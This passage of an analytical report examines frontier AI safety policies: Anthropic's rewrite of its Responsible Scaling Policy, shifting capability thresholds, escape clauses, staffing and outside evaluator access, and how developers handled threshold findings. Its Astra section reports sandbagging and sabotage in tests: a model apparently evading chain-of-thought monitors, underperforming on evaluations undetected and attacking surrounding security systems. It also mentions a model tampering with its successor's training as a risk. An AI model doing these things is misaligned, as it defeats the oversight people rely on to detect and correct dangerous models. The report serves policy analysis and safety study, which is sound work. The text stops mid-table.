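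He was well placed to notice the pressure on risk assessment, because he began advising Anthropic on the policy about a year after the company adopted it and reported to the Responsible Scaling Officer. But he was also an advocate for rewriting the policy, and this pressure is one of his main arguments for the rewrite. He started pushing for it in February 2025, a month after joining full-time, and he takes significant responsibility for the result.

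Karnofsky's account is good evidence that at least one person close to the decisions felt the pressure, and companies seldom volunteer this sort of information. It is weaker evidence that the decisions were sound, because people whose interests affect their judgement often sincerely believe they are being fair, and he doesn't describe any borderline decision in enough detail for a reader to check it. Williams and Freund, who write for the research organisation GovAI, describe the same incentive, but they present it as part of Anthropic's reasoning, so their description isn't independent evidence.

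### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic originally committed to a system of safety levels that "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 2.2 of the policy still described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

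Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped that general promise. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still promises to maintain the ASL-3 protections it already had in place.

The stronger safeguards are now recommendations. For models that could dramatically speed up AI research, Anthropic recommends that developers protect the weights roughly to RAND's security level 4, which is meant to stop theft by states. It also recommends that they make a strong argument that the models won't cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, thorough logging of its AI development, and systematic tests of its models' alignment.

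According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start with a high level of future safeguards that it could lower if competitors did less, but now it starts with a lower level that it will raise only if others do more or if Anthropic has a clear lead.

Later versions haven't restored the promise. Under version 3.4, Anthropic would delay development or release in two situations, both involving a model that has crossed its threshold for automated AI research:

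- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it stops believing that it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong safety argument. It must then match their overall reduction in risk.

Neither rule covers a close race in which one competitor has weak safeguards, the case Anthropic worries about most. The company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but it doesn't promise to. Williams and Freund also find it unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to meet the commitments it still makes regardless of what competitors do.

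Some of the old incentive remains, because a finding that a model has crossed the AI research threshold could still lead to a delay if Anthropic is ahead. The company could avoid the delay by deciding that its lead isn't significant, and outsiders may find that decision just as hard to check as a capability finding.

### The competitive argument

Anthropic argues that if one company stopped to build safeguards while others carried on without them, the world might not be safer, because the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. PC Gamer reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the chief executives of Anthropic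 and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without regulation.

This argument holds only if competitors are close behind and less careful, and if Anthropic's presence at the frontier reduces risk by more than its own models add. Anthropic has an obvious interest in believing these things. In version 3.0, the company acknowledged that the situation it feared hadn't yet arisen, but thought that situation likely enough to prepare for.

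Karnofsky goes further than the official argument. He thinks some companies not far behind the frontier would see a competitor's pause as an opportunity. He therefore thinks AI is wrongly modeled as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company would prefer that everyone slowed down but fears being the only one to do so. If he is right, a promise to pause would do little to persuade those companies to pause too. He chooses not to name them, so readers have to take this partly on trust.

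Williams and Freund agree that the collective action problem is real, but they argue that if only regulation can solve it, Anthropic should be campaigning for regulation harder than it has been.

### A threshold that moved

Version 2.2 had two thresholds for automated AI research, and version 3.0 merged them into one.

| Version | What a model had to be able to do | What Anthropic had to do in response |
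|---|---|---|
| 2.2, lower threshold (AI R&D-4) | All the work of an entry-level remote researcher | Have ASL-3 security, and argue that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels |
| 2.2, higher threshold (AI R&D-5) | Dramatically accelerate the scaling of AI | Have security against theft by states, at a minimum, and probably make a similar argument |
| 3.0 | Compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one | Pursue its own safety goals, with security against states as a recommendation for the industry |
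| 3.4 | Replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress, plausibly through automation | Much the same as under 3.0 |

The timing of Anthropic's policy change looks suspicious. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the lower threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult. Two weeks later it removed that threshold, so it no longer had to determine whether new models crossed it. It also removed the duty to argue that the risks from misalignment were acceptable.

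But a positive finding at the lower threshold wouldn't necessarily have been a large burden. Anthropic already had ASL-3 security, and it published its sabotage report on Opus 4.6 on the same day as the finding, as it had promised when it launched the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5. The finding would have been burdensome mainly if it brought the higher threshold closer, because staff would then have to check that the model hadn't reached that one too. Karnofsky had also been arguing for the rewrite for a year, so the idea predated Anthropic's difficulty in judging Opus 4.6.

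The later revisions are harder to interpret. The April wording requires the pace of AI progress to double, and an illustration in Anthropic's current policy shows how demanding that is. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computation and their algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, an 81-fold gain. If computation still tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three years' worth of improvement in one. AI could make researchers much more productive without coming close to that.

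In July, Anthropic narrowed the threshold further by deciding not to count AI tools that only offset a slowdown. It reasons that the threshold should mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that if progress has been steady, there may be good reason to expect it to stay steady. However, a model that could replace the whole research staff would now cross the threshold even if progress didn't double.

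A company trying to avoid its commitments might have made some of these changes, but so might one that had trouble defining a vague idea. By July, the company also had less to gain from a narrow definition, because crossing the threshold no longer triggered a general duty to pause.

### Escape clauses

Even the early pause commitments had exceptions. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes the exception METR suggested in its 2023 proposal. Anthropic put its exception in a footnote to version 2.2 of its policy, and OpenAI's 2025 framework has a rule for adjusting safeguards when a competitor releases a high-risk model.

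| | When the exception applies | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 2023 proposal | The developer believes that others' continued scaling poses an unacceptable risk, and has tried everything else, including intensive advocacy for regulation | Tell its employees, board and state authorities that its own scaling is no longer safe, and keep working with governments on limits for everyone |
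| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this poses a serious risk to the world | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to act |
| OpenAI, 2025 framework | Another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Rigorously confirm this, announce the change, judge that it won't meaningfully increase overall risk, and stay more protective than the competitor |

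Williams and Freund note that the first version of Anthropic's policy allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended this exception to cases where any developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI's rule requires an actual release, which outsiders can see, while Anthropic's required only a forecast.

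An escape clause relieves some of the pressure on testing, because a positive finding no longer has to mean pausing alone. But the company then has to judge its competitors, and Karnofsky says it is very hard to know how good their safeguards are, or even how capable their internal models are. Williams and Freund worry that a company relying on such a clause would be tempted to argue that its own model added little risk even when it added a lot. The company would also have to admit publicly that AI had become dangerous, which gives it another reason to put off the finding.

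Anthropic rewrote its policy without invoking the clause. Karnofsky considered keeping the old policy until the company needed the exception, and he concedes that this wouldn't obviously have been wrong. But he expected that nobody would react when the company announced it was using the exception, and that other developers would learn they could drop a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient.

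### People had relied on the promise

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi thanks Anthropic for admitting in advance that it wouldn't keep its promises, but he still considers them broken. He thinks that people relied on them and that the reversal will make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another and coordinate.

In the comments under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one person recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company as Odysseus was bound to the mast, so that he couldn't follow the Sirens. The same commenter had met people who thought it was important to beat China to powerful AI and assumed Anthropic would be able to stop China from stealing its models. Another commenter had discussed security against states with funders and policy researchers and never heard anyone cite Anthropic's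 policy. These are personal recollections, so it is hard to say how many people changed their plans because of the promise.

Anthropic's defenders can point out that the policy always allowed revisions. The first commenter had cited earlier remarks by Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee. Hubinger replied that those remarks addressed a different complaint, that the policy didn't say when the company would pause. He said that it did, and that whether Anthropic might change the policy was a separate matter. That is a fair reading of the text, but it wouldn't have helped someone who wanted to know what the company would actually do.

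Karnofsky accepts that the policy was easy to read as a binding promise and that Anthropic is responsible for this. He wants people to judge revisions on their merits, without assuming that a looser commitment is dishonourable. But promises are useful partly because others can plan around them, so a company that revises one, even for good reasons, makes its next promise less useful.

### Flexible rules leave room for convenient reasoning

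Critics also fear that a company with a vague policy will talk itself into whatever it wants to do. Karnofsky calls this "fair as far as it goes". He answers that AI changes quickly, and a rigid promise can commit a company to something that no longer helps. He also expects honest risk assessments to be easier to write when an unwelcome conclusion doesn't automatically stop the company's work.

Both sides have a point, because they worry about different decisions. When a finding automatically leads to a pause, anyone who wants to avoid the pause has to dispute the finding. When the company can respond as it likes, it can report the finding honestly and then make a self-serving decision to carry on. Outsiders are probably better off in the second case because they learn about the danger, but only if they can act on the information. Even when it can respond as it likes, a company may hesitate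 to publish a high estimate of its own risk because it worries about customers, regulators and lawsuits.

Karnofsky also doubts that the old promise would have restrained a careless company. He expects that if the company had made the promise only to look good, it would have abandoned the promise once keeping it became a burden. This is plausible, but it means neither kind of policy offers much protection against such a company.

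### Would a pause have sent a useful signal?

Williams and Freund argue that a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously and might have led others to act. They doubt that a report describing the risk as unacceptable while still justifying release would have the same effect.

Karnofsky agrees that this could be true in some circumstances, but expects the opposite in the current political climate. With the evidence ambiguous, he thinks a pause would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its competitors raise money and recruit staff. He adds that the leader in a race is in the best position to propose a draw, so a company that falls behind may lose influence over the rules. He hasn't ruled out a pause, and has a private document on when one would be justified, but he has little confidence that he could turn it into a reliable rule.

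Another difficulty for the critics' argument is that the expense that makes a pause credible also gives reviewers a reason to avoid the finding that would trigger it. A required pause would also have revealed less than it seems to. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to act even if it merely couldn't rule the capability out, so a pause might have meant only that the tests were inconclusive. A voluntary pause would reveal more about what the leadership believed.

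In November 2026, Anthropic chose to pause the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced the pause in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back.

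Dropping the promise evidently didn't stop Anthropic from pausing. But the pause covers only general release, while the old commitment also covered training, and it is too recent to show whether Karnofsky was right about how others would react. Anthropic may also write a new rule, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported in October that the company was planning a policy framework on the speed of AI development.

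### The three options Anthropic had

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the rewrite. They became more positive after studying it closely, in particular because they value the new public risk reports and the roadmap of safety goals. Among their other reasons is a comparison of three options:

1. Anthropic could have kept the promise and actually paused when it lacked the safeguards. It would then have fallen behind and, in its own view, lost its ability to do safety research.
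2. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause when the time came, which would have given it a reason to understate how much risk its model added.
3. It could drop the promise, explain why, and add other measures, such as regular public reports on risk.

They prefer the third because they think it is better to be honest about constraints than to leave in place a commitment the company won't follow. They already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, so the rewrite was a smaller loss for them than for people who had believed the promise.

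The third option still has part of the second option's problem. Under version 3.4, Anthropic can still justify going ahead partly by arguing that its models add little to the risk from other developers' models. If this argument plays a major role, the board and the outside trust must approve the report, and the company must describe how it compares with competitors and what it has done to encourage regulation. These conditions make the argument harder to abuse, but Anthropic still has an incentive to understate the added risk.

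The comparison also leaves out the option of keeping part of the promise. Williams and Freund themselves say that Anthropic could have made more commitments that didn't depend on competitors, such as a minimum level of investment in its safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability.

### Pressure or distortion?

Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard shortly before it had to meet it, which is the clearest case of the company changing a standard so late. Version 2.1 of its policy excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the people ASL-3 security had to stop. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic activated ASL-3 later that month.

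Anthropic explained the change by saying that the weapons threat behind ASL-3 involves many people getting access to an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft by one of the few employees capable of it. This makes sense for that threat. But the company could have made the same argument when it wrote the standard, and it narrowed the requirement just before claiming to have met it. The change may have corrected a badly written rule, made the rule fit what staff had managed to build, or both.

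Some evidence counts against this distortion. Anthropic activated ASL-3 when it could have kept arguing that its model was safe. OpenAI declared that Astra had reached Critical, but it also judged the safeguards sufficient, so the finding didn't block the release.

The evidence for pressure is good, because the incentive follows from the rules and someone who worked on the decisions says he felt it. The evidence for distortion is mostly that Anthropic narrowed one standard and removed one threshold when they were becoming awkward, though it published a plausible reason each time. Nobody has identified a finding that independent experts would clearly have decided differently on the same evidence. But a biased call on a borderline case would be very hard for outsiders to spot, so the lack of a proven example is only mildly reassuring.

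Pressure does some damage even if every decision is fair. In the earlier example, a cleared model had a 2.5 percent chance of being dangerous with strict reviewers and 6.7 percent with lenient ones. An outsider who thinks the reviewers are equally likely to be strict or lenient should put the chance at about 4.8 percent. Strict reviewers would get little credit for their work, because the outsider would consider their cleared models almost twice as risky as they are.

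## How do staffing, authority and access limit both halves?

A company with honest reviewers could still fail to carry out its policy. It might have too few people to run the tests and build the safeguards, or the people who find a danger might have no authority over the departments that have to deal with it.

When OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it expected safeguards for more capable models to require planning and coordination across the company "beyond what's needed to measure capabilities".

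### Why safeguards involve more departments than tests

A small research team can run most capability tests. It needs the model, enough computing power, and experts who can write the questions and judge the answers. It may also need the training team to produce a version that rarely refuses requests. Once the team has written up the results, its work is mostly finished until the next model. Laboratory trials with novices take far more people, but they are rare.

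A misuse filter has to work every day for as long as the company offers the model. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky listed tasks for Anthropic's classifiers that involve much of the company. Plans that Anthropic published in October 2024 show what some of these tasks require.

Engineers first have to build the classifiers into the production systems, where they screen requests and answers in real time. Anthropic planned for the classifier to update its score while the model was still writing, to keep delays short. Cost also matters because the classifiers run on an enormous number of harmless conversations. For checks that could wait, Anthropic considered using a small, cheap model for the first scan and sending anything suspicious to a stronger one.

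The filters then need regular updates. When someone finds a new jailbreak, staff have to retrain and retest the classifiers. If they can't fix the problem immediately, they can adjust the model's prompting in the meantime, and human reviewers have to be available for the difficult cases.

Customers complain when a filter blocks harmless work. Suppose a company handles 100 million harmless requests a day and its filter wrongly blocks one in 10,000. If one in a hundred of those blocks leads to a complaint, and each complaint takes 15 minutes to handle, support staff have 25 hours of work a day, which is more than four full-time jobs. If the filter wrongly blocked ten times as many requests, the company would need more than 40 people to handle the complaints.

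Some customers ask for exemptions. A vaccine laboratory, for example, might need answers that the filter blocks. Anthropic planned to check whether such customers were trustworthy and whether their work was beneficial, so it would need staff who can investigate customers and staff who understand the science.

Partners that offer Anthropic's models on their own platforms must run the same classifiers as Anthropic, because an attacker can choose the platform with the weakest protection. If one partner's filter is outdated, attackers could use that platform to avoid much of the protection on the others.

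Security involves even more of the company. Anthropic's 2024 plans included buying employees' computers directly from vetted manufacturers, sweeping its offices for surveillance devices, and planting fake model weights to expose intruders, none of which a research team can do alone.

The Responsible Scaling Officer coordinated the work on the filters by taking part in decisions across the company that might affect them and meeting regularly with people from many departments. Karnofsky thinks the policy got results mostly because anyone who put one of its goals at risk would meet resistance and might have to answer to someone more senior. Such a system depends heavily on the leadership continuing to care about those goals.

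### Who turns a test result into a decision?

For each automated test, OpenAI sets an indicative threshold, a score that suggests a model may have reached a capability threshold. Staff put the scores into a Capabilities Report, along with anything that affects how to interpret them, and send it to the Safety Advisory Group. The group reviews the report and either determines whether the model has crossed the capability threshold or asks for a deep dive.

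The group considers all the evidence, including how sound the tests were, so a high score alone doesn't determine the outcome. If the scores stay below the indicative thresholds, the group may recommend no further action. An automated test that models fail too easily could therefore end the process before anyone looks more closely.

The group can't enforce its conclusions. OpenAI's leadership, defined in the framework as the chief executive or their designee, appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. The leadership can reject the group's recommendations or decide without its participation, and OpenAI says the group has no power to "filibuster". The leadership also decides what resources the safeguards receive. The person who accepts a finding can therefore immediately assign staff to deal with it, but a chief executive who is reluctant to delay a model can also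 leave the safeguards short of people.

OpenAI's board can reverse a decision or order a different course of action. Its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports from leadership, but it would have to suspect a problem to know what to ask for. Employees can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, subject to limits on sensitive information, and can report possible violations.

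At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the determination. In April 2026, Anthropic authorised the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside trust that the board consults on policy changes, to request external reviews of the company's Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Anthropic also committed to brief the trust regularly.

These additions let the trust check the evidence behind a determination, but not reverse the determination. The trust's power to approve reports that rely on competitors' risk, described earlier, is stronger but narrow. OpenAI's board has a broader power to overrule, but may have little reason to use it if it doesn't get an independent review.

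### The same experts have to do both jobs

A biologist who can write a hard test of a model's laboratory advice is also well placed to judge whether a filter blocks the right answers. OpenAI includes attacks by human experts among its methods for both examining in depth what a model can do and measuring whether safeguards work. Karnofsky warns that safety-minded employees do much of the work these policies create, which may take them away from what should be their top priorities.

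Because of this shortage, time spent on testing delays safeguards. Suppose ten specialists spend four weeks testing each new model, and their company releases a model every twelve weeks. That leaves two thirds of their time for safeguards, so a set that would take them 18 uninterrupted weeks takes 27. If the company starts releasing a model every six weeks, only a third of their time is left and the same safeguards take 54 weeks.

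The company now tests twice as often, which shortens the wait between tests by six weeks, but its lead time has grown by 27 weeks. If scores double every four months, those extra weeks alone almost triple the necessary warning margin. More frequent testing can therefore leave a company less prepared, unless it hires more specialists or finds a way to test with fewer of them.

OpenAI relies on automated tests partly because it now releases models more often. It also expects to reuse many safeguards, so most releases should need few new ones. Both measures save specialists' time, but they help least when a model has a new kind of dangerous capability, because staff then have to write new tests and build new safeguards at the same time.

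### How much time and access do outside evaluators get?

Outside evaluators could add expertise that a company lacks, but Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that, until recently, they often tested only a model's final checkpoint, shortly before its public release.

Suppose an evaluator receives a model three weeks before release. One of METR's time-horizon evaluations takes at least one to two weeks, which leaves at most a week or two to investigate surprises and write up the results. If the results are alarming, the company can still delay the release, but it can't build safeguards that take six months by the planned date. A test this late can inform the decision to release the model, but it gives almost no early warning.

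Apollo argues that some of the most severe risks of losing control of a model may arise while the company is using it internally, often long before release. For example, the model might tamper with its successor's training. Apollo also points out that many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. An evaluator with access only to the model can study its capabilities, and so can check much of the detection protocol. But the evaluator can check very little of the response, because they can't find out whether the company monitors every place where the model runs, or what staff do when they see something worrying.

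Apollo stands to benefit from this argument, since it is preparing to become the kind of embedded evaluator it recommends. But its point about timing doesn't depend on trusting Apollo, because evaluators who arrive after training can't catch anything during training.

The company usually controls the terms of outside evaluation as well. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, if the company decides that a release warrants deeper testing, it works with outside evaluators to test the model's capabilities "when available and feasible".

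In October 2026, Anthropic gave a team from METR much more access. As CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported, six METR employees received company hardware, office space, and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report, described three levels of access:

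| Level | What evaluators can see | Whether they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest (SecureBio and others) | What they need for a narrow review | Only with Anthropic's permission |
| Middle | More information | Without Anthropic's approval |
| Highest (only METR so far) | Nearly what an employee can see | Without approval, though Anthropic can ask for limited redactions |

The redactions may cover customer data, legally privileged information and details of how the models are built. METR can publicly describe the kind of material Anthropic removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified. This makes it harder for the company to hide an embarrassing finding by claiming it is confidential.

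SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit, is at the lowest level, even though biology is where Anthropic has had the most trouble telling whether its models are dangerous. METR could publish a finding about biology, but SecureBio, which specializes in the subject, would need Anthropic's permission.

Six people may also be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs predicted that the team would spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents while also trying to design its own evaluations. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to the inspectors regulators place permanently in large banks, but Krell replied that banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. John Strand, who owns another security firm, welcomed the access and hoped it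 would become standard.

A small team is more likely to find a bad habit that shows up in many documents than a bad decision recorded in only one. If six METR staff can read a tenth of the relevant documents, chosen at random, they have a 10 percent chance of seeing a particular memo. If a problem shows up in 20 documents, they have an 88 percent chance of seeing at least one of them (1 − 0.9^20).

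The access evaluators get may also differ from the access they were promised. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, credits AI companies for letting evaluators in, but argues that the companies aren't giving them the full employee-like access they promised, because they have intellectual property to protect. METR's reports will be better evidence, since its staff will know what they asked for and didn't get.

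More evaluators would help, but suitable people are scarce. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise in assessing frontier models among the requirements for evaluators, including an understanding of how evaluations go wrong. Evaluators also shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. Many people with that expertise probably gained it by working for an AI company, where they may have received shares. Anthropic is working with METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has had early discussions with several other organisations.

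### Staff and computing moved to safety in 2026

By November 2026, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the first group came mainly from the teams that train the company's models and run them for users.

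These moves are good evidence that a chief executive can redirect a lot of people, but weaker evidence that Anthropic now has enough people doing this work. That depends on how many were already doing it, how many are needed, and what skills they have. Engineers who have run large training jobs could probably help secure the weights fairly soon, but they can't replace biologists who know which answers a filter should block.

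Moving people from training to safeguards also slows the growth of capabilities, so it could help even before they finish any safeguards. Anthropic delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, so its slowdown wasn't limited to public releases. Six weeks is about a quarter of the six-month lead time used in the earlier examples. The extra time is useful if the safeguards are nearly ready, but not if staff are just starting on them.

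Mathur also reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Unlike the staffing figures, this count measures results rather than effort. The fixes are also the kind of broad security work that Karnofsky worried the company had neglected. But outsiders can't tell from the count how serious the issues were or how many remain.

The clearest figure for OpenAI is the estimate, described earlier, of the compute its new monitoring system uses, which Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. If OpenAI had no spare chips, it would have to cut the monitored work by about 17 percent to make room. The system uses this compute for as long as it runs, so the figure is a sign of continuing commitment, but it doesn't measure how much of the danger the monitoring catches.

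Safety work competes for computing power with a company's other work. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) reported that OpenAI's researchers apply to top executives for computing credits. People close to the company said that researchers who didn't work on language models often got too little or none. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, denied that the company was neglecting long-term research and said such research still received most of its computing power. The dispute was about research in general, but a safety team that depended on the same executives would face the same risk of losing computing power to product work.

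Computing can't replace the people who respond to an alarm. To meet OpenAI's 30-minute deadline for checking alarms, staff in three teams must be available at all times. Covering one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four people working 40 hours each. With one person on duty in each team, OpenAI would need about 13 people, before allowing for holidays and illness.

Responders also need practice. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI gave safety drills a lower priority and shifted its attention to continuous attacks on its own safeguards. Those attacks can reveal a weak filter, but a drill is a better test of whether the person on duty overnight knows how to stop a training run and has permission to do it.

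## What happened when developers reported a threshold reached or could not rule it out?

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have each had to apply their policies to a model that might have been dangerous. The table lists five cases from 2025 and 2026. In every case, the developer began to respond before it had shown that the model had the dangerous capability. A developer later showed this only for GPT-6 Astra.

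| Model and domain | Evidence | Wording of the finding | Response | Time from finding to response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, cyber (Google, March 2025) | Gains on cyberattack tasks, enough to pass the alert threshold | A later version could reach the critical level "in the next few months" | Faster work on mitigations, and a response plan | Work had begun when Google reported the alert |
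| Claude Opus 4, biology (Anthropic, 22 May 2025) | Tests no longer supported a strong case that the risk was low | Could not rule the threshold out | ASL-3 safeguards | None; they were ready at release |
| ChatGPT agent, biology (OpenAI, 17 July 2025) | No definitive evidence of meaningful help to novices | Treated as High, as a precaution | Safeguards for High | None; they were ready at release |
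| GPT-5.3-Codex, cyber (OpenAI, 5 February 2026) | No definitive evidence that it had reached High | Treated as High, as a precaution | Safeguards for High | None; they were ready at release |
| GPT-6 Astra, cyber (OpenAI, August to September 2026) | Strong test results and expert assessments, later working attacks on hardened software | "Cannot rule out" Critical on 7 August; Critical on 1 September | Pause of work that lacked new controls, then stronger safeguards and release from 3 September | A day to the first pause, about four weeks to release |

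### Acting without proof

The Gemini 2.5 Pro case came closest to how alert thresholds are meant to work, because Google used the warning to prepare. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) quotes Google's announcement in the model card that it had accelerated its mitigation work. Google still offered the preview to users, since its policy calls for a plan after an alert but not necessarily a delay. But a warning of a few months is only useful if the safeguards take less time than that. If they took six months, as assumed in the earlier examples, Google could have been late despite the alert.

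In the next three cases, the developer applied safeguards at release without proof that the model was dangerous. Anthropic did this when it applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4. Two months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which can use a browser and other tools on a person's behalf. OpenAI acknowledged in the *ChatGPT agent System Card* (2025) that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied its safeguards for High capability. It took the same approach to cybersecurity for a programming model in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026).

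A developer can treat a model as dangerous and act even when its tests can't settle whether it is. This makes sense when the response places little burden on the developer. Under the earlier cost rule, a developer that can't rule out a capability may well judge danger likely enough to justify filters, but not a long pause. In these three cases, the developer had the safeguards ready and could release the model on schedule, so it had little reason to wait for proof.

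The disadvantage is that outsiders learn what the company did but not whether the model was dangerous. A company that can't rule out a danger may still think it unlikely, so Newman and colleagues read too much into the new safeguards when they called them "an implicit admission that the risks are real". In the same article, they argued that private companies shouldn't be the only ones to decide what is safe enough. That argument is stronger, because in all five cases the developer judged both its own model and its own response.

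A developer can also go from assuming a threshold has been reached, as a precaution, to concluding that it has, without announcing the change. In September 2026, OpenAI still described its first High model in cybersecurity as one it had "treated as" High, but by then it described a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as assessed at that level.

A developer that announces its finding at launch can do much of the work on safeguards beforehand, which could explain the lack of delay in these three cases. In June 2025, a month before the launch of ChatGPT agent, OpenAI announced that its models were approaching High in biology and outlined stronger safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The dates are therefore weak evidence of the true lead time, and they can't be used to determine whether an earlier model should have had the same safeguards.

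### How OpenAI handled Astra

OpenAI could not wait until launch to address its finding on Astra, because safeguards for a Critical model have to work during development. On 6 August 2026, after a few days of tests and expert assessments, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in cybersecurity, meaning that Astra might be able to attack many well-protected systems without human guidance. The company announced this the next day. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* noted that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified Astra as Critical.

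OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security controls, which included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and better encryption of the model's weights. It also began monitoring all use of Astra with tools. Previously, it had required monitoring only for reinforcement learning and evaluations. On 18 August, OpenAI reported that some Astra training and evaluations met the controls but that a significant number of workloads were still on hold.

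In the same announcement, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* states that this was not a pause on all research, training or customer products. The company restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, but continued to hold back some smaller experiments.

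Meanwhile, staff were collecting stronger evidence about what Astra could do. The model had a perfect score on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but it might have seen those flaws in its training data. Staff therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, and Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also found and used two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led assessments, it built working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

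On 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra met the Critical threshold, less than four weeks after saying it could not rule the capability out. Anthropic stayed in the grey zone in biology for longer, which supports the earlier suggestion that cyber capabilities are easier to demonstrate. But this is only one case, and Astra may have been so far past the threshold that the evidence was unusually easy to find.

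OpenAI also judged the safeguards sufficient and began releasing the model on 3 September. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model's most advanced cyber abilities.

The published evidence for that judgement is mixed. In tests with cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but if each attempt were independent, an attacker with 20 attempts would still have an 83 percent chance of getting past the refusals at least once (1 − 0.915^20). The attacker would then have to get past OpenAI's classifiers and account monitoring. The announcement gave no pass mark for the whole system, so readers can't tell how close the safeguards came to failing.

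OpenAI also set traps to test whether a model given a very hard task would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56 percent of the tests that simulated the original benchmark, while Astra never did. No attempts in 100 tests would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 percent, and a model might hold back because it recognised the trap.

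The second possibility is harder to dismiss because OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported at launch that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors inspect, and was less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being caught, and it could sometimes complete sabotage tasks undetected.

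These were adversarial tests, and OpenAI found that Astra violated restrictions less often overall than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. The monitoring result still affects both detection and response. If monitors can't spot deliberate underperformance, a future model's low score will be weaker evidence that it is safe, and the same monitors will be less reliable as a safeguard. This doesn't weaken the Critical finding, because it rests on attacks that worked.

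### What the policy required and what OpenAI improvised

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the Preparedness Framework required the slowdown. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, wrote that the policy had committed OpenAI to pausing development once a model reached Critical. Both accounts are partly right. The table compares what OpenAI did with the framework's April 2025 text.

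| What OpenAI did | What the framework asked for |
|---|---|
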